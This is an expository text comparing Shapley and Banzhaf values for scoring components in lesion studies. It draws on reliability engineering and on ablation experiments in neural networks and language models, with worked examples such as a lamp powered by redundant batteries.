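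Pump 1's Shapley value falls too, from 1/3 to 1/4, even though it isn't divided by a total. With the fourth pump connected, pump 1 no longer makes a difference when the other three all work, but it now makes a difference in two more cases where exactly two others work. The Shapley value gives the lost case a weight of 1/4 and each new case 1/12, while the Banzhaf value gives every case 1/8. Shapley values still allow some comparisons between systems, because by Young's strong monotonicity, a component's Shapley value never falls if none of its marginal contributions do. But efficiency means that the scores can't all rise while the whole outcome stays the same.

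The total doesn't matter for ranking components, because multiplying every score by the same positive number changes the total but not the order. In practice, the Shapley and Banzhaf rankings are also often close. Karczmarz and colleagues compared them for the inputs of models built from decision trees. On three of four datasets, both put the 20 most important inputs in the same order. The Banzhaf values were also faster to compute and less prone to rounding errors. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) likewise describes the two rankings as often similar.

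The Shapley and Banzhaf values can rank components differently. Suppose a four-stage production line earns 100 a day only if all four stages run, and a separate machine earns 20 a day. Each stage ranks above the machine under the Shapley value (25 to 20) but below it under the Banzhaf value (12.5 to 20). Naudot and colleagues find no single best index and suggest checking what would change under a different one before relying on a ranking.

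### Reaching the Shapley value without assuming a total

Defenders of the Shapley value have a good reply to these objections, since its scores can have a fixed total even if no axiom requires one. For systems whose outcome is 0 or 1 and never gets worse when a component joins, the Shapley value is called the Shapley–Shubik index, and several theorems derive it from other conditions. These theorems replace additivity with *transfer*, the condition that if a redesign makes additional sets of components work, the change in the scores depends only on which sets those are.

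*Characterization of the Shapley-Shubik power index without the efficiency axiom* (Einy and Haimanko, 2011) replaces efficiency with a *gain-loss* axiom: if one player's power rises, someone else's must fall, though not necessarily by the same amount. Together with transfer, symmetry and dummy, this axiom uniquely determines the Shapley-Shubik index. As a claim about components, it has the same flaw as efficiency, though it sounds much weaker. Redesigning the machine that needs all three parts so that any two suffice doubles every part's Banzhaf value. The axiom forbids such a change, and only someone who already thinks of influence as a fixed total would want to forbid it.

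Laruelle and Valenciano (2001), in *Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf Indices Revisited*, use a more exact balance between gains and losses. Suppose battery A's wire is cut, so that A and C no longer light the lamp by themselves. Under the Shapley value, A and C lose 1/6 each and B gains 1/3, so the total gain equals the total loss. Under the Banzhaf value, A and C lose 1/4 each and B gains only 1/4. Again, it's hard to see why gains and losses of influence should balance.

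Haimanko (2025), in *On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index*, has a more interesting condition. Take a system in which all $n$ components matter somewhere, remove one at random, and score the damaged system, with zero for the removed component. On average, each component's score should be the same as before:

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j \in N} \phi_i(v_{-j}),$$

where $v_{-j}$ is the system with $j$ permanently off. In the machine that needs any two of its three parts, removing one part leaves two that are both needed, with a score of 1/2 each. A part's average over the three possible removals is $(0 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3 = 1/3$. That equals its Shapley value in the whole machine, but not its Banzhaf value of 1/2.

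Haimanko proves, without assuming efficiency or symmetry, that only the Shapley–Shubik index satisfies this condition together with transfer and dummy. For each group of two or more components and each member of it, the condition only has to hold in one system where no component is indispensable and the group has a nonzero Harsanyi dividend.

The restriction to systems without an indispensable component matters a great deal. The lamp has one. C scores 1/2 when either battery is gone and 0 when C itself is gone, so its average is 1/3, only half its Shapley value. The general formula, which Haimanko traces to work from 1989, needs another term:

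$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n}\Big[\sum_{j \neq i} \phi_i(v_{-j}) + v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})\Big].$$

The added term is the single-lesion score. For C it is 1, which gives $(1/2 + 1/2 + 1)/3 = 2/3$. The term is zero only for components that the system can spare, and experimenters often find components that it cannot spare, such as the essential genes in the yeast model.

Where the condition does apply, it has an attractive meaning for lesion studies. If each specimen arrived with one random component already broken, an experimenter would get the same scores, on average, as from intact specimens. Haimanko also notes that the damaged systems together contain all the information about which sets of components work in the original.

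But summing the condition over all components shows that the total score in the whole system must equal the average total in the damaged systems. The credit that a removed component loses must therefore pass to the remaining components. People who think of influence as a fixed stock will accept this, but others have been given little reason to. The condition is most convincing when the remaining components take over the lost component's work, as a spare pump does.

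## What do the Shapley and Banzhaf weights say about components that fail?

Reliability engineers study machines whose parts break down over time. In *New results on the Barlow-Proschan and Natvig measures of component importance*, Natvig and Gåsemyr give two reasons for scoring the parts: to decide which ones to improve, and to draw up a repair checklist for a machine that has stopped. Under simple assumptions, the field's two classic scores, from 1969 and 1975, equal the Banzhaf and Shapley values respectively, although nobody derived them from ideas about fairness. In *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other*, a 1981 report for the US nuclear regulator, Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip wrote that apparently no one had noticed the connection before.

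Both scores are probabilities of physical events. An engineer can therefore check whether the assumptions behind the weights are true of a particular machine.

### The reliability polynomial

Suppose that each component $i$ works with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. The *reliability function* $h$ gives the probability that the whole system works. For the lamp C with its two batteries, write $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the three probabilities. At least one battery works with probability $a + b - ab$, so

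$$h(a,b,c) = c(a + b - ab) = ac + bc - abc.$$

This is the earlier formula $AC + BC - ABC$, with probabilities in place of zeros and ones. The same replacement works for any system, because the probabilities of independent events multiply. *Computing system signatures through reliability functions* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2012) explains that game theorists, following Guillermo Owen, call this polynomial the *multilinear extension*. "Multilinear" means that no probability appears squared or to any higher power.

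### Birnbaum importance and the Banzhaf value

The mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed scoring each component by the probability that it is critical, meaning that the system would work with it and fail without it:

$$I^B_i(p) = h(p \text{ with } p_i = 1) - h(p \text{ with } p_i = 0) = \frac{\partial h}{\partial p_i}.$$

The difference equals the derivative because $h$ is linear in $p_i$. So *Birnbaum importance* also measures how fast the system's reliability rises as component $i$ becomes more reliable, which helps an engineer decide which component to improve.

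For the lamp, the derivatives are $c(1-b)$ for battery A, $c(1-a)$ for battery B and $a + b - ab$ for C. If every component works half the time, they equal the Banzhaf values, 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4. Owen (1975) proved that the derivatives equal the Banzhaf values in every game when every component works half the time, because all states of the other components are then equally likely.

Few engineers would accept a machine whose parts are broken half the time. If every part of the lamp works 90% of the time, C scores 0.99 and each battery 0.09, much closer to the single-lesion scores of 1 and 0. Differences in reliability between components can also reverse their ranking. Huseby and Dahl's lecture notes *STK3405* describe a system that runs if component 1 works or if components 2, 3 and 4 all work. With every probability at 1/2, component 1 scores 7/8 and the others 1/8 each. But if component 1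 works only 10% of the time and the others 90%, it scores 0.271 and they score 0.729 each. Improving any of components 2, 3 and 4 then helps more than improving component 1, because their route is more reliable.

### Barlow–Proschan importance and the Shapley value

Natvig and Gåsemyr object that Birnbaum's score describes only one moment, leaving the engineer to decide which moment matters, and that a component's score doesn't depend on its own reliability. Barlow and Proschan (1975), in *Importance of system components and fault tree events*, proposed a score meant to show which components most urgently need attention during development. This score, *Barlow–Proschan importance*, is the probability that a component's failure is the one that brings the system down. It covers the system's whole life, from when all its components work until all have failed.

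Suppose nobody repairs the lamp, and its three parts have independent lifetimes with the same distribution. All six orders of failure are then equally likely. Battery A puts the lamp out only if B fails first, A second and C last, so A's score is 1/6. C puts it out in the four orders where C fails before at least one of the batteries, so its score is 2/3. These scores are the Shapley values, because each order of failure is the reverse of an order of switching on.

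The polynomial gives the same result. Let $G(t)$ be the probability that a part is still working at time $t$, and let $f(t)$ be the density of its lifetime. Component $i$ brings the system down at time $t$ if it fails then and is critical at that moment, so its score is

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{\partial h}{\partial p_i}\big(G(t),\dots,G(t)\big)\, f(t)\,dt = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial h}{\partial p_i}(x,\dots,x)\,dx.$$

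Substituting $x = G(t)$ gives the second integral. For battery A it is $\int_0^1 (x - x^2)\,dx = 1/6$, and for C it is $\int_0^1 (2x - x^2)\,dx = 2/3$. These integrals don't depend on the distribution of the lifetimes, so the scores are the same whether the parts last for days or decades.

The substitution also explains why the Shapley value gives every probability from 0 to 1 equal weight. When a part fails, the identical parts that have aged with it all share one probability of still working, which is as likely to lie between 90% and 100% as between 0% and 10%. Leech, in *Power Indices and Probabilistic Voting Assumptions*, shows that the Shapley–Shubik index similarly requires all voters to share one probability of voting yes, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. This is a stronger condition than the Banzhaf index needs, and it looks strange in politics because voters have no obvious reason to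 share a probability.

Marichal and Mathonet work through a five-component system called the bridge. It runs if components 1 and 4 both work or if 2 and 5 both work. Component 3 links these two routes, so 1, 3 and 5 together also suffice, as do 2, 3 and 4. The link is critical only when the other working components are exactly 1 and 5, or exactly 2 and 4. When every component works with probability $x$, the derivative of the system's reliability with respect to the link's is $2x^2(1-x)^2$. Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives the link a Shapley value of 1/15, or 2/30, while each of the other four components gets 7/30. Out of 120 possible orders of failure, the link brings the system down in 8 and each of the others does so in 28. Evaluating the derivatives at 1/2 instead gives Banzhaf values of 1/8 for the link and 3/8 for each of the others.

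In *On the use of power indexes in reliability theory*, Marichal scores a home video system with two disc players, a television, an amplifier and two speakers. The system needs the television, the amplifier, at least one player and at least one speaker. The television and amplifier score 11/30 each, and the four parts with a backup score 2/30 each.

### Why the shares add up to 1

The Barlow–Proschan scores of the bridge add up to 1, while its Banzhaf values add up to 13/8. A component's Barlow–Proschan score is the probability that its failure is the one that brings the system down. If no two components fail at exactly the same time, exactly one failure does this, so the scores must add up to 1. The Banzhaf total isn't fixed, because several components can be critical at once.

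If we ask which failure will stop the machine, efficiency follows from the question, so we don't need to impose it as an axiom. This is a good reason to accept efficiency for that question, but not for other questions about the same machine.

The question is also quite narrow. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip compare the decisive failure to the straw that breaks the camel's back, and note that a component that always fails before the decisive failure scores zero. Suppose battery A is so old that it always dies before battery B. A is never the last to fail, so it scores zero, even though the lamp would have kept its spare if A had lasted longer.

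Natvig proposed a different score, based on how much longer the system would run if the component were repaired once, when it failed, to its condition just before the failure. Dividing each component's gain by the sum of the gains makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose the lamp's parts all have the same constant failure rate, so that an old part is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. Natvig's formula then gives C 7/12 and each battery 5/24, while the Shapley value gives 2/3 and 1/6. Even for parts with the same failure rate and shares that sum to 1, the right weights depend on whether the engineer cares about which part's failure stops the lamp or how much running time is lost when each part fails.

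### Parts with different lifetimes

Equal lifetimes are a strong assumption, since a lamp and a battery rarely wear out at the same speed. In *On the extensions of Barlow-Proschan importance index and system signature* (2011), Marichal and Mathonet derive what replaces the Shapley weights when lifetimes differ or depend on each other. The score is still an average of marginal contributions:

$$I_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} q_i(S)\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

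where $q_i(S)$ is the probability that the components which outlast $i$ are exactly those in $S$. The scores add up to 1 as long as no two parts fail at the same instant. They equal the Shapley value for every system only if the $q_i(S)$ equal the Shapley weights. The lifetimes need not be independent for this. Identical parts in the same hot room may all tend to fail early, but every order of failure is still equally likely.

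If the lifetimes are independent and each part has a constant failure rate $\lambda_i$, the formula splits each Harsanyi dividend $d_T$ among the members of $T$ in proportion to their failure rates, whereas the Shapley value splits it equally. If the lamp, C, fails half as often as a battery, it gets 1/3 of each pair's dividend and 1/5 of the $-1$ for all three components. Its score is $1/3 + 1/3 - 1/5 = 7/15$, and each battery scores 4/15. Myerson's bargaining rule gave the same scores when the lamp's gains counted double. An engineer can get the weights here by measuring failure rates, while Myerson had to choose them.

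The table shows how the lamp's scores depend on the way its parts fail. Unless the table gives a different rate, all parts have the same constant failure rate, and nobody repairs them.

| How the parts fail | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the same rate | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| C at half the batteries' rate | 4/15 | 4/15 | 7/15 |
| C at a quarter of the batteries' rate | 16/45 | 16/45 | 13/45 |
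| A at twice the rate of B and C | 1/6 | 1/4 | 7/12 |
| The last battery's rate doubles when the other dies | 2/9 | 2/9 | 5/9 |

In the third row, each battery outranks the lamp, although only the lamp is indispensable to the system. Natvig and Gåsemyr prove that an indispensable component scores at least as high as any other if it is at least as likely to have failed by any given time. A very durable lamp doesn't meet that condition.

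The scores in the fourth row break the symmetry axiom. The two batteries are interchangeable in every lesion experiment, but B scores higher because it is more likely to be the last battery to fail. For machines that wear out, treating interchangeable parts equally therefore relies on a factual assumption about their lifetimes that can be false.

When failures have a common cause, the scores can add up to more than 1. For example, if a flood kills both batteries at the same instant and the lamp goes out, each battery's failure coincides with the system's. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip warn that failures in complex systems such as nuclear plants often share a cause or trigger one another, so assuming independence may severely limit a model's accuracy.

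### Repair

When engineers repair failed parts, the system can fail many times, and a component's score becomes its long-run share of those failures. Natvig and Gåsemyr give a formula in which this share is proportional to the component's Birnbaum importance divided by the average length of its cycle of working and repair. The Birnbaum importance is calculated from the fraction of time each part works.

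If all the lamp's parts have the same cycle and each works a fraction $r$ of the time, then each battery's share is $(1-r)/(4-3r)$ and C's is $(2-r)/(4-3r)$. At $r = 1/2$ the shares are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, which are the Banzhaf values rescaled to add up to 1. At $r = 0.9$ they are 1/13, 1/13 and 11/13, and as $r$ approaches 1 they approach the single-lesion scores. When repair is prompt, the two batteries are rarely down at the same time, so C causes almost every outage.

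Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip used a similar three-part system to show that the Shapley result depends on assuming that failed parts aren't repaired. Equal lifetimes aren't enough, because repair keeps returning the system to states where most parts work, or where few do if repairs are slow.

### Systems that can improve when a part fails

Engineers call a system *coherent* if losing a part can never make it start working again. In *Birnbaum's Measure of Component Importance for Noncoherent Systems*, Andrews and Beeson (2003) observed that all existing importance measures assumed coherence, and extended Birnbaum's measure to noncoherent systems.

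The game-playing network that Fakhar and Hilgetag studied was not coherent, because removing an input to neuron 0 undid the damage from cutting the neuron's connection to itself. In a simplified version with only these two parts, the player freezes if the input works and the self-connection doesn't. If the self-connection fails first, the player freezes, then recovers when the input fails. If the input fails first, the player never freezes.

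The Shapley value of the self-connection is 1/2, and the input's is −1/2. The total is 0 because the player works both with all its parts and with none. In general, when every order of failure is equally likely, a component's Shapley value is the probability that its failure stops the system minus the probability that its failure restarts it. A component can therefore score near zero even if its failure often stops the system, provided it restarts the system about as often.

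The Shapley value has a similar interpretation when outcomes aren't simply on or off. If a network's accuracy falls a little each time a component fails, a component's Shapley value is the average fall in accuracy when that component fails.

### Does a trained network fit this picture?

A trained network's accuracy can fall gradually and sometimes rises after a lesion, but neither fact prevents us from interpreting the Shapley value in terms of failure. The order of failure is a harder problem. Artificial neurons don't wear out, and all of a network's components work in ordinary use. An experimenter makes the lesions, so there are no lifetimes to measure and no fact about which neuron would fail first.

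The Shapley value treats the components of such a network as if they failed one by one, in random order, until none were left. For the 19 neurons of the game player, it gives a weight of 1/19 to each possible number of other working neurons, from 0 to 18, so a neuron's contribution when only one other works counts as much as its contribution when 17 others do. The Banzhaf value assumes instead that each component is independently off with probability 1/2. With 1,000 other components, more than 99% of its weight falls on states where between 450 and 550 of them work. Neither rule puts much weight on states in which only a few components of a large network have failed.

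Some networks lose components at random. For instance, faulty memory cells can disable parts of a network stored on a chip. If each component fails independently with probability 1%, Birnbaum importance at $p = 0.99$ describes the damage much better than the Shapley or Banzhaf value. Many artificial networks are also trained with *dropout*, which switches units off at random to keep the network from relying too heavily on any of them. When dropout switches off each unit independently with probability 1/2, the Banzhaf value averages over the same states that occur in training. A stroke tends to destroy neighboring neurons together, so a score for stroke damage would need weights based on which neurons die together.

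## What is being shared when the fully ablated system has no meaningful output?

A machine stops when all its parts have failed, so its outcome is 0. But a neural network with all its components switched off still produces outputs, and these still receive a score. For example, an image classifier in this state may assign the same class to every picture, and it will be right whenever that class comes up. The efficiency axiom requires the components' shares to add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, so the total to be shared depends on the ablated network's score, $v(\emptyset)$.

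The problem doesn't arise in game theory, where a coalition without members earns nothing by definition. To treat attribution methods as game-theoretic values, *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) allows all outcomes to be shifted by a constant. But if $v(\emptyset)$ is arbitrary, subtracting it from every outcome makes the other outcomes arbitrary too.

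### How much depends on one measurement

Suppose that $v(\emptyset)$ rises by $\delta$ while every other outcome stays the same. The fully ablated system enters component $i$'s score only through $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$, the effect of switching $i$ on first. The Shapley value gives this difference a weight of $1/n$ and the Banzhaf value a weight of $1/2^{n-1}$, so the scores become

$$\phi_i - \frac{\delta}{n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \beta_i - \frac{\delta}{2^{n-1}}.$$

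Suppose a faulty light meter reads 0.6 when lamp C and its batteries A and B are all off, but works correctly otherwise.

| Rule | $v(\emptyset)$ | A | B | C | Total | C's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 | 67% |
| Shapley | 0.6 | −1/30 | −1/30 | 7/15 | 2/5 | 117% |
| Banzhaf | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 5/4 | 60% |
| Banzhaf | 0.6 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 3/5 | 4/5 | 75% |

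Every component's Shapley value falls by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. But the batteries now have negative values, as if they made the lamp darker, and C is credited with more than the whole outcome.

An error of $\delta$ in $v(\emptyset)$ shifts each Shapley value by $\delta/n$. The average Shapley value is the total divided by $n$, so the error distorts the percentages just as badly with 10,000 components as with three. It can also change the sign of any score close to zero, and most scores in large networks are. The error has much less effect on the Banzhaf value. With 19 components, it shifts each score by less than a 200,000th of $\delta$.

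### 80 points out of how many?

Fakhar and Hilgetag interpret their Shapley values as percentages of the game player's average score of 337. They write that a neuron with a value of 80 accounts for 23% of the network's performance. That would be right if the fully lesioned network scored 0, but they don't report its score, and even random play averages 148 points. They also tested two control networks. One received noise in place of the game screen and averaged 175, and the other had shuffled connection weights and averaged 129.

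| If $v(\emptyset)$ is | Total to share | A value of 80 is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 337 | 24% |
| 129 (shuffled weights) | 208 | 38% |
| 148 (random play) | 189 | 42% |
| 175 (noise as input) | 162 | 49% |

One of Fakhar and Hilgetag's checks hints at which row is right. They scored the 51 connections of the network that received noise, and none had a considerable Shapley value, although this network averages 175 points. By efficiency, the 51 shares add up to $175 - v(\emptyset)$, so if they are all near zero, $v(\emptyset)$ is probably not far from 175. This is a rough estimate, since 51 shares of one point each would add up to 51. With every connection cut, neither noise nor the game screen can reach the output, so the fully lesioned player should score the same in both experiments. A connection with a value of 80 would then account for about half of what the connections add, instead of a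 quarter.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020) likewise set out to divide $v(N)$ itself in *Neuron Shapley*, but their formula divides $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. They scored the filters of two image classifiers. A filter is a unit that detects one pattern anywhere in a picture. Subtracting $v(\emptyset)$ hardly matters for Inception-v3, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, because guessing is right only about 0.1% of the time.

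It matters a lot for their other network, SqueezeNet, which classifies photographs of faces by gender with 98% accuracy. The test photographs are split 40–60 between the two classes, so a broken network that always gives the same answer scores either 40% or 60%. In one experiment, accuracy dropped sharply from 60% to 40% as Ghorbani and Zou removed more filters. There are therefore either 58 or 38 percentage points to divide among the filters, depending on which answer the broken network gives.

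### Most of the evidence can come from broken networks

Even with a sensible $v(\emptyset)$, the Shapley value can depend mostly on systems that don't work. It weights every number of working components equally, so about half of its weight falls on systems missing more than half of their components. Ghorbani and Zou switched off filters in random order and found that Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters, was useless once about 10% were gone. SqueezeNet, which has 2,976, stopped working once about 20% were gone. For Inception-v3, roughly 90% of the Shapley weight therefore falls on networks that no longer work.

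Ghorbani and Zou avoid running most of these networks. For each random order, they start with the whole network and remove one filter at a time until accuracy falls below a threshold, then give the remaining filters a contribution of zero. They set the threshold at 20% for Inception-v3 and 60% for SqueezeNet in one appendix, but mention 10% in another. This rule makes the calculation about ten times faster, but it changes the total contribution. Inception-v3 has an accuracy of 74%, so with a threshold of 20%, the contributions in each order add up to somewhat more than 54 percentage points, and they never run the fully ablated network.

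Removing the 10 highest-scoring filters cut the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference. This is good evidence that the top-ranked filters are important, but it doesn't test the percentages attributed to them.

Others have used similar shortcuts for language models. In *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, Fekete and Bjerva (2024) scored the 144 *attention heads*, units that move information between words, in each of two models on picking the grammatical sentence out of two. They stop sampling an order once fewer than half of the heads remain. Guessing gets 50% on this task.

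All these shortcuts assume that switching a component on in a broken network makes no difference on average. That is plausible when the outcome is accuracy, because accuracy has a floor at the level of guessing. It is much less plausible when the outcome is the network's *loss*, which is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. A network that gives equal probability to each of 1,000 classes has a loss of 6.9. One that gives the right answer a probability of one in a billion has a loss of 20.7, and loss has no upper limit.

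Suppose a classifier's loss rises from 1 to 7 when the first tenth of its components are ablated, and to 21 when all of them are. The Shapley values divide the full 20-point increase among the components, but 14 of those points reflect the difference between guessing and being confidently wrong. A component could therefore get a high score mainly for making an already broken network less confident in its wrong answers.

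### What should a switched-off component output?

The outcomes of damaged networks also depend on what the experimenter substitutes for a missing component's output. *Zero ablation* uses zero, *mean ablation* uses the component's average output over some set of inputs, and *resample ablation* uses its output on a different, randomly chosen input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. If a neuron's output normally varies between 9 and 11, setting it to 0 is a drastic intervention. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) notes that zero ablation removes both an attention head's average output and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

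Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, show how much can go wrong with a model that has only two inputs:

$$f = w\,(x_p - 2)(x_q - 3), \qquad x_p = 3,\; x_q = 4.$$

The output is $w$. Setting $x_p$ to 2 or $x_q$ to 3 makes the product zero, so these are the right values for "off". The table compares them with setting both inputs to 1.

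| Values when off | Both off | Only $x_p$ on | Only $x_q$ on | Both on | Share of $x_p$ | Share of $x_q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $w$ | $w/2$ | $w/2$ |
| 1 and 1 | $2w$ | $-2w$ | $-w$ | $w$ | $-w$ | 0 |

Both rows satisfy all four Shapley axioms. The wrong baseline changes the outcomes of partly ablated systems as well as $v(\emptyset)$, so here the two inputs lose even their equal ranking.

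Real networks come with no formula for finding the right baseline. Ren and colleagues measured how much of the original interaction between inputs survives masking and how much new interaction the masking creates, so lower scores are better. On handwritten digits, averages scored 0.30 and zeros 1.17, but on small color photographs, zeros scored 0.66 and averages 0.80. Baselines they trained for the purpose beat both, scoring 0.22 on the digits and 0.12 on the photographs.

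For components, the choice of replacement matters most when little of the network is left. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, identified the small set of components behind each of a language model's predictions. Replacing only these components changed the prediction in 81% of cases with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with resampled outputs. When Oskin instead kept these components and replaced all the others, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled outputs. Most of what this model's components contribute works against the predicted word, so setting the others to zero also removes that opposition.

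*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes zero ablation as too aggressive, because the researchers had to keep more components with it than with mean ablation to maintain good performance.

Lesioning one component at a time does not avoid the problem either. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well single lesions identify backup heads in the language model GPT-2 small, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The lesions scored 0.60 when they replaced a head's output with zeros, 0.69 with resampled outputs and 0.75 with the mean output.

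### The best constant

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) explains these disagreements by separating two kinds of damage. *Deletion* is the loss of the information the component carried about the current input. *Spoofing* is the harm done by the replacement itself, which may make the rest of the network treat the input as a different one or put the network in a state that never occurred in training. An experimenter who wants to know what a component contributes cares only about deletion.

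Their solution, *optimal ablation*, replaces the component's output with the constant that gives the lowest loss. No other replacement that ignores the input can do better. Even a random replacement can't, because its expected loss is an average of the losses of the constants it might take, which can't be lower than the lowest of them. Any extra loss under another method must therefore come from spoofing.

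Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences the model has to finish with the right person's name. For the median component, optimal ablation caused only 11% as much loss as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. On this evidence, most of the loss that the older methods measured came from the replacement values.

Optimal ablation would also give $v(\emptyset)$ a clear meaning. If every path from input to output runs through a switched-off component, the network gives the same answer for every input, and the optimal constants make that answer the best fixed one. For the gender classifier, this should give 60% accuracy rather than 40%.

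The best constant for one component depends on which others are off. Li and Janson call it intractable to fit new constants for every candidate set of components, and a Shapley estimate needs many sets. Fakhar and Hilgetag used about 70,000 combinations of lesions for their small network. A researcher could fit the constants once and reuse them, but they would not be optimal for most sets.

Mean ablation is a compromise that takes little compute, but it measures something narrower than it seems to. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resampled outputs preserve whatever is the same across all the inputs. If every test sentence needs a name at the end, a fully mean-ablated model may still give names a high probability. The components responsible for this then get no credit for it, which is fine if we want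 to know how the model chooses between names but misleading if we want to know how it completes the sentence.

When the question is about faults, the replacement value should be the one the fault produces. If broken memory cells on a chip always read zero, an engineer should use zero and count any confusion it causes as part of the fault's effect.

### Three possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to report shares relative to a stated reference. A researcher can say that a filter accounts for 2 of the 38 points by which a network beats always giving the more common answer, rather than that it is responsible for 5% of the network's accuracy. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the fully mean-ablated model as its reference when measuring how much of a model's performance a few components can sustain. It subtracts the reference score from both the few components'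 score and the whole model's score, then divides the first difference by the second.

The reference must be the measured $v(\emptyset)$, because replacing it with the chance level would shift the Shapley value of each of the $n$ components by $-\delta/n$, where $\delta$ is the chance level minus the measured value. Stating the reference tells readers what the total means, but the scores still depend on all the broken, partially ablated networks.

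Giving up efficiency removes the need for a meaningful total, but the choice of replacement rule matters. Errors in $v(\emptyset)$ barely affect the Banzhaf value, yet it would be a very poor choice for Inception-v3, because it averages over networks with about half of the filters off and this network stops working once a tenth are off. The Shapley value at least gives a tenth of its weight to networks that still work. A weighted Banzhaf value, in which each component works with a high probability $t$, does much better. At $t = 0.95$, only about 5% of the filters are off at a time, and an error of $\delta$ in $v(\emptyset)$ changes each score by $\delta(1-t)^{n-1}$, which is effectively zero.

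The remaining option is to lesion only a few components at once, then either average the results or fit a regression to them. In *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) estimate Shapley values for layers by removing at most four at a time. They argue that models missing many layers guess at random, so the omitted contributions are close to zero. They accept that leaving these out makes the scores too high but say the ranking stays accurate.

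If the omitted contributions were all zero, the percentages would be accurate too, because the omission would multiply every score by the same factor. But Zhang and colleagues found that removing a single layer usually does little harm, except for a few crucial early layers. A model that has lost five or ten ordinary layers may therefore still work, and what a layer contributes to such a model should count toward its Shapley value. The 47.6% of Llama3 70B's performance that they attribute to four layers is a share of the summed scores from light lesions, which need not equal those layers' share of $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.

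Removing only a few components at a time also misses the contribution of components with many backups. If any one of five batteries could power a lamp, an experimenter who never removed more than four components at once would conclude that the batteries do nothing.

Researchers can test whether the broken networks affect the attribution by running a sample of them and checking whether each component's contributions average zero across that sample. If every average is zero, averaging over light lesions that cover the whole working range gives the same percentages as the Shapley value. Otherwise, the Shapley value partly describes how broken networks behave, and the light-lesion average is a better guide to the working network.

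## How should credit be given to redundant and idle components?

If lesioning a component changes nothing, the component may be useless, it may have a backup, or it may itself be a backup that is idle while the rest of the system works. The relevant axioms are symmetry and dummy.

### More backups, less credit

Suppose lamp C has $k$ batteries, any of which can light it. When the parts come on in random order, C gets the credit unless it comes before every battery, which has a probability of $1/(k+1)$. In that case the first battery gets the credit, so

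$$\phi_C = \frac{k}{k+1}, \qquad \phi_{\text{battery}} = \frac{1}{k(k+1)}.$$

| Number of batteries | Each battery | All batteries together | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 1/30 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| 9 | 1/90 | 1/10 | 9/10 |

Adding a battery reduces the credit each of the other batteries gets, and it also shifts credit from the batteries as a group to C. With nine batteries, the group gets only a tenth of the credit, even though removing all nine would still put the lamp out.

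This shift is correct for an engineer who wants to know which failure will stop the lamp. If all ten parts fail in random order, C will probably fail before the last battery does. But the same numbers are misleading for someone who wants to know whether the lamp needs batteries.

One way to answer that question is to score the batteries as a group. Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Union Shapley Value*, score a group $G$ by what the system loses when all its members go at once. Their formula takes the Harsanyi dividends from the uniqueness proof and counts each share $d_T/|T|$ once for every set $T$ that overlaps the group:

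$$U_G(v) = \sum_{T \cap G \neq \emptyset} \frac{d_T}{|T|}.$$

The battery group then scores $k/(k+1)$, the same as C, because the lamp doesn't light if either is missing. However, a group's score is no longer a share of the outcome. For example, if two components can each produce an outcome of 1 alone, the pair scores 3/2.

### Four answers for identical copies

In a version without the lamp, $k$ generators can each power a whole building. A generator makes a difference only when all the others are off.

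| Rule | Score per copy | 2 copies | 10 copies | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lesion score | 0 | 0 | 0 | What do we lose if this copy fails now? |
| Banzhaf value | $1/2^{k-1}$ | 1/2 | 1/512 | How likely are all the other copies to be off, if each is off half the time? |
| Shapley value | $1/k$ | 1/2 | 1/10 | How likely is this copy to be the last to fail, if they fail in random order? |
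| Largest marginal contribution | 1 | 1 | 1 | How much can this copy add at most? |

All four rules satisfy symmetry. It's hard to object to equal credit for equal copies, but the axiom leaves open whether each copy should get nothing, a fraction or everything. The Shapley value's $1/k$ comes from adding efficiency. (Interaction scores, which measure joint effects directly, are negative for a pair of copies.)

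If credit were money, it would be impossible to give every copy the full amount, but some things can be shared without being used up. Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources*, consider institutions that pool their data to train a model, which each can then have in full. They replace efficiency with a weaker requirement that nobody receives more than the full value and at least one member receives all of it. Together with symmetry, this gives each of $k$ identical contributors the full value. Credit for what a component can do is similar, because one generator's ability to power the building does not reduce another's.

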